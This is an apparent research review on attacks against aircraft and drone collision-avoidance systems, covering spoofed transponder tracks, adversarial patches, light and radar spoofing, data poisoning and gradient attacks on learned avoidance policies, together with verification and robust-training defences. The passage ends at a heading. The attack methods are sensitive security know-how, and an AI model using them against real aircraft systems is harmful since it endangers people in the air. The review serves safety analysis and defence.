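An aircraft with a spoofed GPS receiver produces a false ADS-B track, but the aircraft is real and its crew is not trying to deceive anyone. Someone could also broadcast the track of an aircraft that does not exist. The interference counts do not include these ghost aircraft, and the Washington intruder was not one. Hoag and Sirigu found that it broadcast no ADS-B and behaved like an old transponder that only answers queries.

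A false track on a public tracking website may not come from a radio signal. These sites combine data that the owners of many receivers send over the internet, so anyone able to submit data could add an invented aircraft without transmitting anything. The aircraft would appear on the website, but no receiver in a cockpit, on a drone or at air traffic control would detect it. A screenshot of an odd track is therefore poor evidence of an attack on aircraft.

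Data from several independent receivers make it easier to tell a real broadcast from an injected track. A real broadcast from an aircraft at cruising altitude reaches many ground stations and often a satellite, while an injected track may appear in the data from only one contributor. Effects on other aircraft are stronger evidence that a signal was transmitted. At Washington, ground receivers recorded resolution advisory messages from eight aircraft, and their crews reported the advisories by radio. Aireon, which receives aircraft broadcasts by satellite, also found the alerts in its data. The false replies must therefore have reached the aircraft over the air, and tampering with a website could not have created the episode.

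### The limits of incident records

Records of interference depend on who reports it. On the evening of 9 November 2026, GPS failed for about 20 minutes over the Netherlands and neighbouring countries. According to ioplus' *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026), GPSwise counted around 50 affected aircraft, and seven crews bound for Schiphol reported trouble to Dutch controllers. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) bases its higher count on another analysis of tracking data and adds that the Belgian air navigation service had received no reports.

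Crews that do not need GPS when they lose it have little reason to report the loss, so controllers may hear from only a fraction of those affected. Tracking data can also miss interference. Hexbird's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026) points out that GPSJAM's daily interference map stayed green on 9 November. The day's normal flights probably outweighed the 20 minutes of interference.

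In the United States, the FAA cannot fill these gaps by monitoring. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the FAA has no defined capability to detect all spoofing and jamming in real time. The FAA can investigate only after someone reports an incident, according to AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*.

Ghost aircraft are even harder to count. The Washington reconstruction was possible because the ghost imitated an old transponder, which made each aircraft broadcast the ghost's altitude, distance and bearing. If the ghost had used a Mode S address, the broadcasts would have contained only that address. Aircraft would have broadcast nothing about a ghost that caused only a traffic advisory. The few known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often false traffic occurs, especially if crews treat a single unexplained alert as an ordinary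 fault.

The records are even less informative about intent. Analysts traced the interference of 9 November to a likely source at sea level in the North Sea. Six Russian-flagged ships were in the wider area, but nobody has established that any of them was responsible. Estonia and Finland blame Russia for jamming in their region and Moscow denies it, according to *Senator warns FAA over insecure air traffic control links*. Even where interference is clearly deliberate, its operators may not be targeting airliners.

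The harm that follows interference is also a poor guide to the intent behind it. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny and could not land in fog. Russian air defence missiles then exploded near it, and at least 38 of the 67 people on board died when it crashed in Kazakhstan. Figuet told Hunt that interference was not the main cause but had kept the aircraft from landing where it should have. In May 2026, an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico while the US military was jamming GPS in the area, killing all four people on board. AVweb reports that the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

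Missing traffic data often has a more ordinary cause than jamming. After the Potomac collision, investigators found that FAA ground stations had received no ADS-B broadcasts from the Army helicopter for 730 days. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told the Senate Commerce Committee that eight other helicopters of the same model in the battalion did not transmit even with ADS-B switched on. They had stopped transmitting between May and November 2023, and investigators did not yet know why. Anyone relying on ADS-B alone could not have detected those helicopters.

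## Tests of attacks on cameras, radar and learned aircraft detectors

An aircraft with its own camera or radar can detect a helicopter that transmits nothing, and false ADS-B or transponder messages do not affect either sensor. An attacker has to deceive the sensor or the software that interprets its readings, which for cameras is usually a neural network. Nobody appears to have published an attack test on a neural network that detects other aircraft from an aircraft in flight. The evidence comes from related problems, such as overhead cameras that detect parked aircraft, drones that follow people, and car radars. How much of this evidence applies depends largely on how few pixels a distant aircraft fills.

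### How a camera detector finds an intruder

*AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public benchmark for camera-based avoidance. At each time step the camera takes a picture, and YOLOv8, a general-purpose object detection network, draws a rectangle (bounding box) around anything it classes as an aircraft and assigns a confidence score. If it detects one, the system passes the intruder's position to a table loosely modelled on the vertical logic of ACAS X, which selects a climb, a descent or no action. The researchers trained the network on 64,800 images from a flight simulator and tested it on 7,200 others.

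| Test images | Aircraft found | Detection score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.7% | 0.866 |
| Intruder within 150 m | 98.3% | 0.979 |
| Intruder at 150 to 500 m | 96.0% | 0.942 |
| Intruder beyond 500 m | 81.8% | 0.714 |
| Boeing 737-800 | 98.8% | 0.983 |
| King Air C90 (twin turboprop) | 89.7% | 0.852 |
| Cessna Skyhawk (light aircraft) | 84.4% | 0.750 |
| High, thin cloud | 93.0% | 0.900 |
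| Clear sky | 90.5% | 0.856 |
| Low, grey cloud | 84.6% | 0.783 |

The detection score, mean average precision, combines the share of aircraft found with the share of detections that are correct. False detections were rare, at about 0.3%. Results were worse in clear weather than in most cloud conditions, perhaps because aircraft stand out against a pale background but blend into the terrain in clear air.

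Smyers and colleagues then simulated 8,640 encounters that would all have ended in a near mid-air collision without avoidance. With avoidance, 14.3% still did. In a nearly head-on encounter at these speeds, two aircraft close at about 130 metres per second, so an intruder first detected at 500 m is less than four seconds away. In that time, an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute gains only about 100 feet, the vertical limit in the benchmark's definition of a near-collision. The simulator supplied the intruder's position once the network had detected it, so the 14.3% does not reflect errors in estimating its distance.

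A real camera system has to estimate that distance. In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) tested such a system on a drone that used no radio data about the intruder. Its detector, AirTrack, first aligns two successive greyscale frames to cancel the camera's motion. One network then searches the whole frame, a second re-examines the most promising areas and a third rejects objects that are not aircraft. AirTrack's distance estimates were noisier than its direction estimates, so the designers filtered them separately.

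According to Kapoor and colleagues, AirTrack needs an intruder to span at least 14 pixels for a 95% chance of tracking it. With their cameras, a six-rotor drone reached that size at 287 m and a small winged one at 525 m, which left 13 to 14 seconds before a head-on collision at the speeds they flew. In the test flights, the system kept the required separation in all six runs with the intruder above the horizon but failed in four of six with the intruder below it. In 12,000 simulated runs, it failed 10% of the time with the intruder above the horizon and 91% of the time with the intruder below. The designers acknowledge that the avoidance software's mathematical safety guarantee holds only if the cameras never miss an intruder.

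*AutoODD* (2025), the closest thing to an attack test on an air-to-air detector, also tests AirTrack. It describes a program that automatically searches for conditions in which a system fails. The search covers difficult surroundings but does not include an attacker.

### Patches that hide parked aircraft

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a learned model make a mistake, often by changes too small for a person to notice. An adversarial patch concentrates the change in one area, where it may be obvious, so that an attacker can print it and place it in the scene. A program adjusts the pattern until the model fails on many images. The attacker knows the model's internal parameters in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack.

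Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, tested patches as camouflage for military aircraft on the ground. They added the patches digitally to satellite and aerial images, then ran YOLOv2 on them, an earlier detector in the same family as the AVOIDDS network. Covering any part of an aircraft makes it harder to recognise, so they compared each patch with a square of random noise of the same size.

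A patch one-tenth the width and height of the aircraft's bounding box cut the detection score to 37.8%, compared with 94.0% for noise of the same size. Doubling the patch's width and height cut the score to 5.6%, but noise of that size also cut it to 52.3%. A patch beside the aircraft had much less effect, with a score of 83.3% compared with 99.0% for noise. The scores treat the detector's results on the unaltered images as correct, so they do not count aircraft it missed in those images.

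Later researchers printed patches, which Adhikari and colleagues had not done. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes printed patches that lowered a detector's confidence in cars seen from the air by 25% to 85%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports drops in the detection score of up to 87.86% in white-box tests and 85.48% in black-box tests, along with physical trials on scale models. The small difference between the two figures suggests that an attacker can sometimes hide an aircraft from overhead cameras without knowing the exact detector.

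These cameras all look down on objects whose shape and surroundings change little. An intruder in flight may appear head-on, in a turn or from below, and its image grows as it approaches. *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (2022) leaves to future work patches for an aircraft's underside that are trained on images of the aircraft in the sky.

### How many pixels a patch would cover

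Suppose an intruder 10 m across is 2 km away and the camera has 2,448 pixels across a 75-degree view. The number of pixels that the aircraft spans is approximately:

n = (10 / 2,000) × (180 / π) × (2,448 / 75) ≈ 9

The aircraft appears 0.29 degrees wide, and the camera records 32.6 pixels per degree, so the aircraft would be about nine pixels wide in the image. Patches with the proportions that Adhikari and colleagues tested, a tenth to a fifth of the aircraft's width, would be one or two pixels wide. That is too few to record a pattern, so the camera would capture only a dot of the patch's average colour.

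The aircraft reaches AirTrack's 14 pixels at about 1.3 km, roughly ten seconds before a collision at 130 metres per second. A patch 2 m wide would span ten pixels only at about 375 m, with three seconds left. Nobody has measured how many pixels a patch needs against such a detector, but if it needs about ten, the system would have seven seconds to start its manoeuvre before the patch could work. The attack would also have to succeed in frame after frame, at distances where the AVOIDDS detector found more than 95% of aircraft.

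An aircraft's small size in the image could also make it easier to hide. The network has little information about an aircraft nine pixels wide, so its confidence may be only just above the threshold, and a small loss of contrast could push it below. Plain noise covering only 4% of the box halved the score for parked aircraft. Even without an attack, the AVOIDDS detector missed 18% of aircraft beyond 500 m.

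A printed pattern on a distant aircraft is unlikely to defeat one of these detectors. Paint that matches the background is a simpler threat and does not depend on a weakness specific to neural networks. Given the results for intruders below the horizon, the detector's natural failures matter more than either threat. A printed pattern would cover more pixels on a large aircraft or in a high-resolution image, so it could become a more serious threat as cameras improve.

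### Patches carried by another drone

A patch could also fill more of the picture if another aircraft carried it close to the camera. At 20 m, a patch half a metre wide spans about 47 pixels in the example camera. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues studied this kind of attack in *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), on a small network that lets a palm-sized drone follow a person. The network estimates the person's position from a 160-by-96-pixel camera image, and the drone steers by that estimate.

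The first study, which was white-box and involved no flights, optimized a patch and where to place it in the image so that the network would report a position chosen by the attacker. On recorded images not used to make the patch, one pattern worked well for up to four chosen positions. Results became more variable with more positions, especially those that were rare in the network's training data. In a follow-up, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023), two robots flew, and the one with the patches led the other away from the person it was supposed to follow.

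The attack is less promising against a collision avoidance system, because a drone 20 m ahead is itself an intruder that a working system should already be avoiding. The attacking drone would also have to stay in front of the camera, which a small drone cannot do when the target aircraft is flying at 60 metres per second. Slow delivery drones in dense traffic are more exposed, because other drones may routinely pass close by.

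### An umbrella that draws drones in

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on commercial drones that track a person by camera. These drones estimate distance from the size of the person's bounding box and fly forward when the box shrinks. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the tracker lock onto a small part of the umbrella. The box shrank, so the drone moved closer, and the new view could make the box shrink again.

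In the white-box tests, the experimenters carried the drone along the ground by hand until the bounding box regained its original size. Against two tracking networks, a pattern designed to keep working at close range brought the drone within half a metre in every run. The experimenters also report that every pattern brought it within 9 m, but the runs started between 6 and 12 m away, so some began within that distance.

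The tests on commercial drones were black-box, with ten flights for each model. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 m away, came within 9 m in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30%, but never crashed. The lighter DJI Neo crashed in 60% of flights and the HoverAir X1 in 80%, both starting about 2 m away. Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on these products. In tests on recorded video, patterns made for one network usually did poorly against others.

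The drones were following a person at close range, not avoiding aircraft, but the weakness that the umbrella exploits could affect any system that infers distance from apparent size. If a patch caused a detector to draw a box half as wide as the aircraft appears in the image, an intruder 500 m away would seem to be 1,000 m away, and the system would detect it but react too late. Estimates that also use how fast the image grows would not necessarily be accurate, since a false box can change size from frame to frame.

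### False obstacles made of light

Many drones avoid nearby obstacles with a stereo camera, which has two lenses a short distance apart. Software finds the same point in both images and calculates its distance as:

z = f × b / (p_l − p_r)

Here f is the focal length in pixels, b is the gap between the lenses, and p_l − p_r is how far the point shifts between the two images. If the software pairs two different points, it calculates a distance to something that is not there.

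Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, caused such false pairings by shining light into both lenses. They did not know the target's software or have access to its images. The attack worked on two stereo cameras and a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, which reported nonexistent obstacles 0.5 to 16 m away. It stopped the drone in flight even when the pilot steered it forward, and in a mode that steers around obstacles it pushed the drone off course. The attack reached 15 m at night and about 8 m by day. It could fail in strong daylight or when the drone was flying fast or high. In the weather trials, the drone flew at 1 m/s, 2 to 3 m above the ground.

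This attack has little relevance to detecting other aircraft at long range, because stereo cameras already do that poorly. On the example camera, whose lenses are 12 cm apart, an object 15 m away shifts by about 13 pixels between the two images, while an aircraft 2 km away shifts by about a tenth of a pixel. The attack matters more in the last few metres around a landing site, where it may make a drone stop or swerve for an obstacle that does not exist.

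Zhou and colleagues also tested a defence, using a camera that can project an infrared pattern and combine the distances measured from it with those from its two lenses. The false obstacle remained in every test, probably because the attacker's light washed out the pattern. They expected the attack could fail if the drone also had radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to compare with its cameras.

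### False radar echoes and jamming

A radar echo contains no address or altitude report to forge, but an attacker can still hide it with noise. An attacker can also send back an imitation of the radar's signal, delayed so that it looks like an echo from a chosen distance.

An attacker has an advantage because its signal travels directly to the radar, while an echo has to travel out and back. Doubling the distance to an intruder cuts the strength of its echo to a sixteenth, but an attacker's signal falls only to a quarter when its distance doubles. Small airborne radars transmit little power, so their echoes are faint and easier to drown out.

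Researchers have measured the effects of these attacks mainly on car radars, and none appears to have published measurements on a small airborne radar. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes jamming that overloaded a car radar's receiver until detection failed, and a low-cost device that shifted measured distances by up to 10 m in either direction. An error of that size could make a car brake for no reason. It would matter much less to an avoidance system that tries to keep aircraft 2,000 feet (610 m) apart, although a false target at close range could still trigger a manoeuvre.

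The attack also depends on the transmitter's direction. *Who is in Control?* (2020) describes an attack that created false obstacles and shifted the apparent positions of real ones, but failed when the transmitter was more than about 10 degrees off the radar's axis. Car radars have a narrow field of view, whereas an avoidance radar has to watch a wider sector, so an attacker may be able to target it from more positions.

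Laboratory results may also exaggerate the threat. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) notes that over-the-air attacks on commercial radars are significantly harder than attacks in simulation or through a cable. The radars' high frequencies, fast internal clocks and protection against noise all make over-the-air attacks difficult.

Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing, according to *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021). An avoidance system can therefore report a jammed radar as unavailable and let the remote pilot or flight software respond, for example by leaving the area. False echoes give no such warning, but their direction can help reveal them. A signal from a single transmitter on the ground normally arrives from below, at an angle that changes as the aircraft carrying the radar flies past. A tracker could reject an intruder whose position always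 lines up with one point on the ground, but a real aircraft taking off or hovering might look similar for a few seconds.

### Microphones and radio detectors

There is even less evidence on attacks against microphones. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) covers detecting drones by their sound, but not attacks on the detector. It treats drones as rare events and sets a strict limit on false alarms, since operators will tolerate very few. An attacker could exploit that limit by playing recordings of drones to cause false alarms, which might lead operators to make the detector less sensitive. Nobody seems to have tested this.

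*On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Drone Localization* (2025) covers a different use of sound, in which a drone works out its own position from the echoes of its rotors. In a white-box attack, the researchers used one external sound source to disturb the estimate. They then reconstructed the interfering sound from the drone's recordings and separated it from the genuine signal. This defence would be harder to use in an avoidance system, because a distant engine is much fainter than the drone's own rotors, and a filter that removes unexpected sounds might also remove the sound of the intruder.

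Ground stations can also find a drone by its radio transmissions. Some convert the signals into an image of frequency against time and pass it to the same kinds of network that search photographs. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) describes attacks on five such networks. The attacks were meant to hide one model of drone while the detector still found others, which would make the failure hard to notice. An aircraft that takes its traffic data from such a station could miss the hidden drone.

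### Corrupted training data

An attacker who can change the training data could also interfere with a detector before it flies, by removing certain kinds of image or labelling aircraft as background. A subtler method is to leave aircraft unlabelled only when they carry a particular marking, so that the network learns to ignore aircraft with that marking. The network would then pass ordinary tests and fail only when such an aircraft appeared.

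*AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) warns that poisoned data could enter during system updates and distort a detector's thresholds. No published experiment appears to have measured the effect of poisoning on a network that detects aircraft in flight. Such an attack is plausible because developers reuse public datasets and pretrained networks. AirTrack, for instance, was trained on Amazon's public dataset of airborne images.

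The AVOIDDS experiments give a rough idea of what missing data would do. Smyers and colleagues trained a second network on only 6,944 images, about a tenth of the full set, all from the Palo Alto area in good conditions. Its detection score was 0.764, compared with 0.866 for the first network, and only 0.657 on late afternoon images. False detections rose from 0.3% to about 12% of the total, but near-collisions increased only from 14.3% to 16.5%.

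This evidence suggests that crude deletion would do limited harm in flight and that ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A hidden marking would escape such tests, but the camera would have to resolve it, and on a distant aircraft it would cover as few pixels as a patch. Poisoning therefore seems more dangerous if it teaches the network to miss a whole type of aircraft, or aircraft against a common background. Testers can also find that kind of failure more easily, provided they test each type and background separately, as the AVOIDDS tools allow.

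### Hardening the detectors

The most direct defense against patches is adversarial training, which adds attacked images with correct labels to the training set. *ARMOR* (2026) applies it to detectors that look down from drones and satellites, for which training images are scarce, and reports robustness gains of up to 0.32 on the measure it uses. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) applies it to runway detection and lets several participants train a network without pooling their images. Adversarial training might also help an aircraft detector, but it can reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and that loss would outweigh the benefit for a network that already misses one distant aircraft in five or six.

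Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour, gives more certainty than attack tests but covers fewer cases. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) applies it to noise and to changes in brightness and contrast. For a given image, the method checks whether the network would classify any altered version differently if no pixel changed by more than a limit ε. If no such version exists, no attack within that limit can succeed on that image. The guarantee does not cover other images, or patches, which change a few pixels by far more than ε.

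Adhikari and colleagues describe another approach, which is to find the patch by looking for areas with unusually sharp or disordered detail and then smooth or mask them. This makes sense for a large aircraft on an apron, but an aircraft nine pixels wide has no such detail to find, and masking the suspicious area could erase the aircraft. They were developing a tool that would instead flag suspicious areas to an operator, which helps only if the operator has time to look.

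Checks over time suit aircraft detection better, because a real intruder moves smoothly. Xie and colleagues tested three such checks against their umbrella, first with a pattern made without regard to the defences and then, for two of the checks, with one designed to evade them.

| Check | What it examines | Alarms without an attack | Alarms, ordinary pattern | Alarms, evasive pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
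| PercepGuard | Whether the box moves as a pedestrian would | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | Agreement with a second detector, and the person's pose | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |
| VisionGuard | Whether the drone's own motion is predictable | Some, depending on the threshold | None at any threshold tried | Not reported separately |

VOGUES did best, but it raised an alarm in 66.3% of cases when the person held a plain umbrella. An operator who relaxed the check to allow ordinary umbrellas would also let most evasive attacks through. The evasive patterns kept nearly all their effect on the tracker. VisionGuard's result is weaker evidence because it came from a single simulated attack sequence.

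Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training or mathematical guarantee designed for trackers of this kind. Attackers can prepare patterns that survive blurring or resizing of the image. Methods that repeatedly process each frame to clean it up are too slow for a drone in flight.

A tracker for aircraft could set stricter limits on motion than one for people, because an airplane cannot stop in midair or jump sideways. But limits strict enough to reject false tracks might also reject a real drone that hovers and turns sharply. The detector in *Demonstrating ViSafe* already rejects objects that do not look like aircraft and smooths its tracks over time. Its designers added these steps to reduce ordinary false detections, and nobody has reported how they perform against a deliberate attack.

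## Tests of attacks on learned avoidance policies

A network that chooses the avoidance manoeuvre receives only a few numbers, such as the intruder's distance, bearing and speed, whereas a learned detector receives thousands of pixels. To cause a wrong manoeuvre, an attacker has to falsify those numbers, for example through transponder replies, position broadcasts or satellite signals. Researchers have tested false inputs on networks that imitate the ACAS Xu table and on policies that learn by trial and error to keep drones apart. They ran all the tests in software and altered the numbers directly, so the results show how a policy reacts to false data but not how hard that data would be to inject.

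### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones, looks up its turns in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older avionics. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes a proposed replacement of about 3 megabytes, in which 45 neural networks approximate the tables. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine ranges for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. In flight, the software would run only the network that matches the current situation.

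A network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder relative to own aircraft's heading, the intruder's heading relative to own aircraft's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It computes a score for each of five advisories, and the software chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn), a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second.

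No aircraft in service appears to use these networks. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, wrote that the FAA was exploring them, but three years later Clavière and colleagues still called them an alternative design. Certification is one obstacle, because under the usual standard for airborne software, developers are expected to show that a program does exactly what its specification requires. A network's specification is a set of examples, and training does not guarantee that the network will reproduce even those. Researchers have nevertheless adopted the 45 networks as a test case for methods of proving networks safe.

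### What verification found

Gopinath and colleagues searched one of the 45 networks for inputs where a small change flips the advisory. They grouped 2,662,704 inputs with known advisories into about 7,100 regions of neighbouring inputs that shared an advisory. They then ran the Reluplex solver on the 40 densest regions, for up to 12 hours each. For a given region and wrong advisory, the solver either proves that the network always scores the right advisory better or finds an input where it does not.

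The solver proved 18 regions completely safe, found counterexamples in six, and reached no result in three. In nine others it ruled out some wrong advisories but ran out of time on the rest. The paper does not account for the other four of the 40 regions. The developers of the networks then proposed a stricter test, in which a counterexample counts only if the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft match those of nearby correct inputs. Four of the six regions still had a counterexample under this test. In some of these cases the network chose a strong left turn where a strong right turn was correct.

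Experts on ACAS Xu accepted these counterexamples as real errors but considered them small-range or border cases of little importance. That view is reasonable for ordinary sensor error, because any system that picks one of five advisories, including the original table, has boundaries between them, and near a boundary the two choices may be almost equally good. However, an attacker could deliberately push the readings towards a boundary, and would gain something wherever the two choices are not almost equal. Nobody simulated encounters from these counterexamples to see how they ended.

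The proofs also cover less than the number of regions suggests. Gopinath and colleagues formed the regions with straight-line distance, but their solver could handle only Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences in each input. With five inputs and the same radius, the solver checked only about 5% of each original region's volume. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, later raised the number of proven regions to 177. In 125 of them the network never chooses a wrong advisory, and in the other 52 it avoids particular wrong ones. They suggested that a monitor could check in flight whether the current input lies in a proven region and switch to a fail-safe action otherwise. The regions would have to cover most of normal flight for the monitor to be practical.

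Clavière and colleagues examined whether an aircraft steered by neural networks stays safe over a whole encounter. In their model, both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the one steered by the networks at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The intruder appears 8,000 feet away and flies straight, the networks choose a turn every second, and a collision means coming within 500 feet. The researchers divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 cells and computed, for each cell, an area that must contain every path the aircraft could take. After 12 days of computing, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. Some of the other 9.7% may also be safe, because the computed areas are larger than those the aircraft could actually reach. The proof succeeded for about 75% of the states in which the intruder approached from the front left or front right, and for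 85% to 100% elsewhere.

This proof assumes that the networks receive exact readings, so it no longer applies once an attacker alters a reading. The method could in principle allow for a limited error by widening the range of inputs at each step, but wider ranges would leave more states unproven.

### Altered readings that flip the advisory

In *ReLUSyn*, Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) searched systematically for input changes that make an avoidance network choose a wrong advisory. Their attacker knows every weight in the network but can change only its inputs. They translated the network into linear constraints and used a standard optimisation program to find the smallest change Δx that makes a chosen wrong advisory rank best. If the program proves that no solution exists, no such attack exists within the limits.

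The limit on each change is a substitute for an anomaly detector, on the assumption that small errors raise no alarm. The ACAS Xu test included no actual detector. It also evaluated each set of inputs on its own, without a flight or a sequence of readings, so a "successful attack" means one wrong advisory, not a collision.

| Readings altered at once | Tries | Wrong advisory found | Mean time per try |
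|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 100 s |
| 2 | 40 | 9 | 549 s |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | 1,452 s |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 5,030 s |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 7,229 s |

The table shows 33 successes in 140 tries, although Kashyap and colleagues give 32 in their summary. An attacker who can alter all five readings can do anything an attacker with four can, so the drop in the last row probably comes from the program running out of time. The counts are therefore minimums. In every row except the last, the number of tries matches the number of combinations of readings and wrong advisories for a single encounter (for one altered reading, five readings times four wrong advisories makes 20). If most tries started from one encounter, the 23% success rate is weak evidence about encounters in general.

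The size of the changes is also unclear, because Kashyap and colleagues allowed each reading to change by up to 5 without stating the unit. Five feet would be a trivial change in distance, but five radians would be most of a full circle in bearing.

A single wrong advisory has little immediate effect, because even a strong turn changes the heading by only three degrees in the second before the software chooses again from new readings. To keep the advisories wrong, an attacker would have to find a new alteration each time, and even the fastest searches took longer on average than a whole encounter lasts. A wrong advisory can affect later ones, because the previous advisory determines which of the 45 networks runs next, but the study did not examine this effect. It also did not apply the same alterations to the original table, so it is unclear how many of the changes in advisory were due to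 the network.

### Gradient attacks on a policy that learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a network through many thousands of simulated encounters, without a table to imitate. The program receives rewards for reaching the destination and penalties for coming too close to other aircraft, and it gradually adjusts the network to collect more reward. Most recent drone policies trained this way change only the speed along a fixed route, and they depend on other aircraft to report their positions. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) explicitly assumes that all aircraft share their identity, position, altitude and speed.

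Some designs keep a conventional collision avoidance system as a backup. In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026), TCAS or ACAS X takes over with a climb or descent when speed changes cannot resolve a conflict. Such a backup helps against false positions only if it measures distance independently of reported positions.

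Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, attacked a policy that steers one aircraft across a two-dimensional airspace. Other aircraft cross the airspace on fixed routes, and the policy can turn its aircraft, speed it up or slow it down. Its inputs describe its own aircraft, the destination and the three nearest other aircraft. Without an attack, the aircraft collided in 2.0% of 500 test flights with ten routes, compared with 11.8% to 15.0% for three other versions of the policy.

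The attack used a standard formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the true input, J measures how far the network has moved away from its preferred action, and ∇ₓJ gives whether raising or lowering each input number would increase J. The attacker shifts every number by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases J. Wang and colleagues mostly used ε = 0.03 on the network's own input scale, and they do not convert this to metres.

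Wang and colleagues then tested how often the attacker needs to act. The network scores its best action furthest above its worst when the choice matters most. An attacker who acted only at those moments, altering 25% of the steps, caused as many collisions as one who altered every step. They plotted the collision rates under attack without listing them, so the increase is hard to state as a number, and they tested no defence.

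The timed attack had much less effect on the weaker policies because their scores were poor estimates of danger and so were of little use for timing the attack. Wang and colleagues concluded that developers should be able to explain such a policy but should keep its internals from outsiders. Secrecy would make this attack harder, but it is a weak defence because alterations made for one network can also work on another, as Gopinath and colleagues point out.

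### False positions that hide a conflict

Since at least 2024, Panda and Guo have studied spoofing designed to cause conflicts. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) simulated a drone that flies to a destination among moving obstacles. The drone receives the obstacles' positions by ADS-B and its own from satellite navigation. The attacker falsifies only the drone's own position.

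One attack adds the same error throughout the flight. The other moves the drone's apparent position away from the nearest obstacle, by up to 8 metres, whenever an obstacle is close. An obstacle 20 metres away could then appear to be 28 metres away, and the policy would do less to avoid it. This second attack is difficult to carry out because the attacker has to know where the drone and the obstacle are and adjust the false signals for that drone.

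Under the second attack, most policies still reached the destination, but they took longer routes and had wrong estimates of how close the obstacles were. Panda and colleagues measured the difference between the smallest apparent clearance and the smallest real clearance. They did not report how many losses of separation this attack caused, which is the most important figure for safety.

### Training against the worst case

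The usual defence is to include an attacker in the training. Panda and colleagues write the objective as a game between two players:

max_θ min_ω E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ ]

The policy's parameters are θ and the simulated attacker's are ω. The reward at step t is rₜ, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over many flights. The inner part of the formula searches for the attacker that does the most damage, and the outer part searches for the policy that does best against that attacker. This is a zero-sum game because whatever one side gains, the other loses. The designer must also limit what the attacker may do, since otherwise no policy could win, and the policy then trains only against disturbances within those limits.

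Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, applied this idea to dense small-drone traffic in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. With probability R at each step, their attacker replaces the true traffic picture with the most harmful false one. They calculated the false picture with a formula instead of training a second network, which avoids a common source of instability. Collision rates stayed near zero with up to 35% of observations corrupted, and the policy did better than one trained without an attacker. They also proved that the loss in safety performance grows at most in proportion to R. This bound applies to average performance, and only for the kind of disturbances in the model.

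Panda and colleagues tried to prepare a policy for attacks that were not part of its training. They began with a policy trained against an opponent that disturbs its manoeuvres, then exposed it to false observations of increasing strength, from 2.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.25 on their scale, and kept the version from 4.0. Training on stronger attacks can erase what a policy learned earlier, so they penalised large changes in the errors of the critic, the network that predicts future reward during training. The extra training took about 2.4 hours on one computer and adds no computation in flight.

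Under the constant position error, the new policy reached the destination in 99% to 100% of flights, compared with 20% to 24% for the best of the other policies trained for robustness. A policy without robustness training did better than those other policies but far worse than the new one. Training for one kind of disturbance may therefore make a policy less able to handle another.

However, Panda and colleagues counted a flight as successful if the drone arrived within 500 steps. They warn that this does not measure freedom from conflicts, so a drone could pass much too close to an obstacle and still count as successful. A separate test counted conflicts, using eight obstacles and a constant error of 0.05 units, one-thirtieth of the drone's protective radius. The starting policy had the most conflicts on average, and the version from 4.0 had the lowest median, but the researchers published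 the results only as a graph.

They also proved that the loss of performance under a new attack stays bounded if the attack changes the critic's errors only slightly compared with the last stage of training. Developers can check this condition in advance only for attacks they have thought of.

### Filters that act in flight

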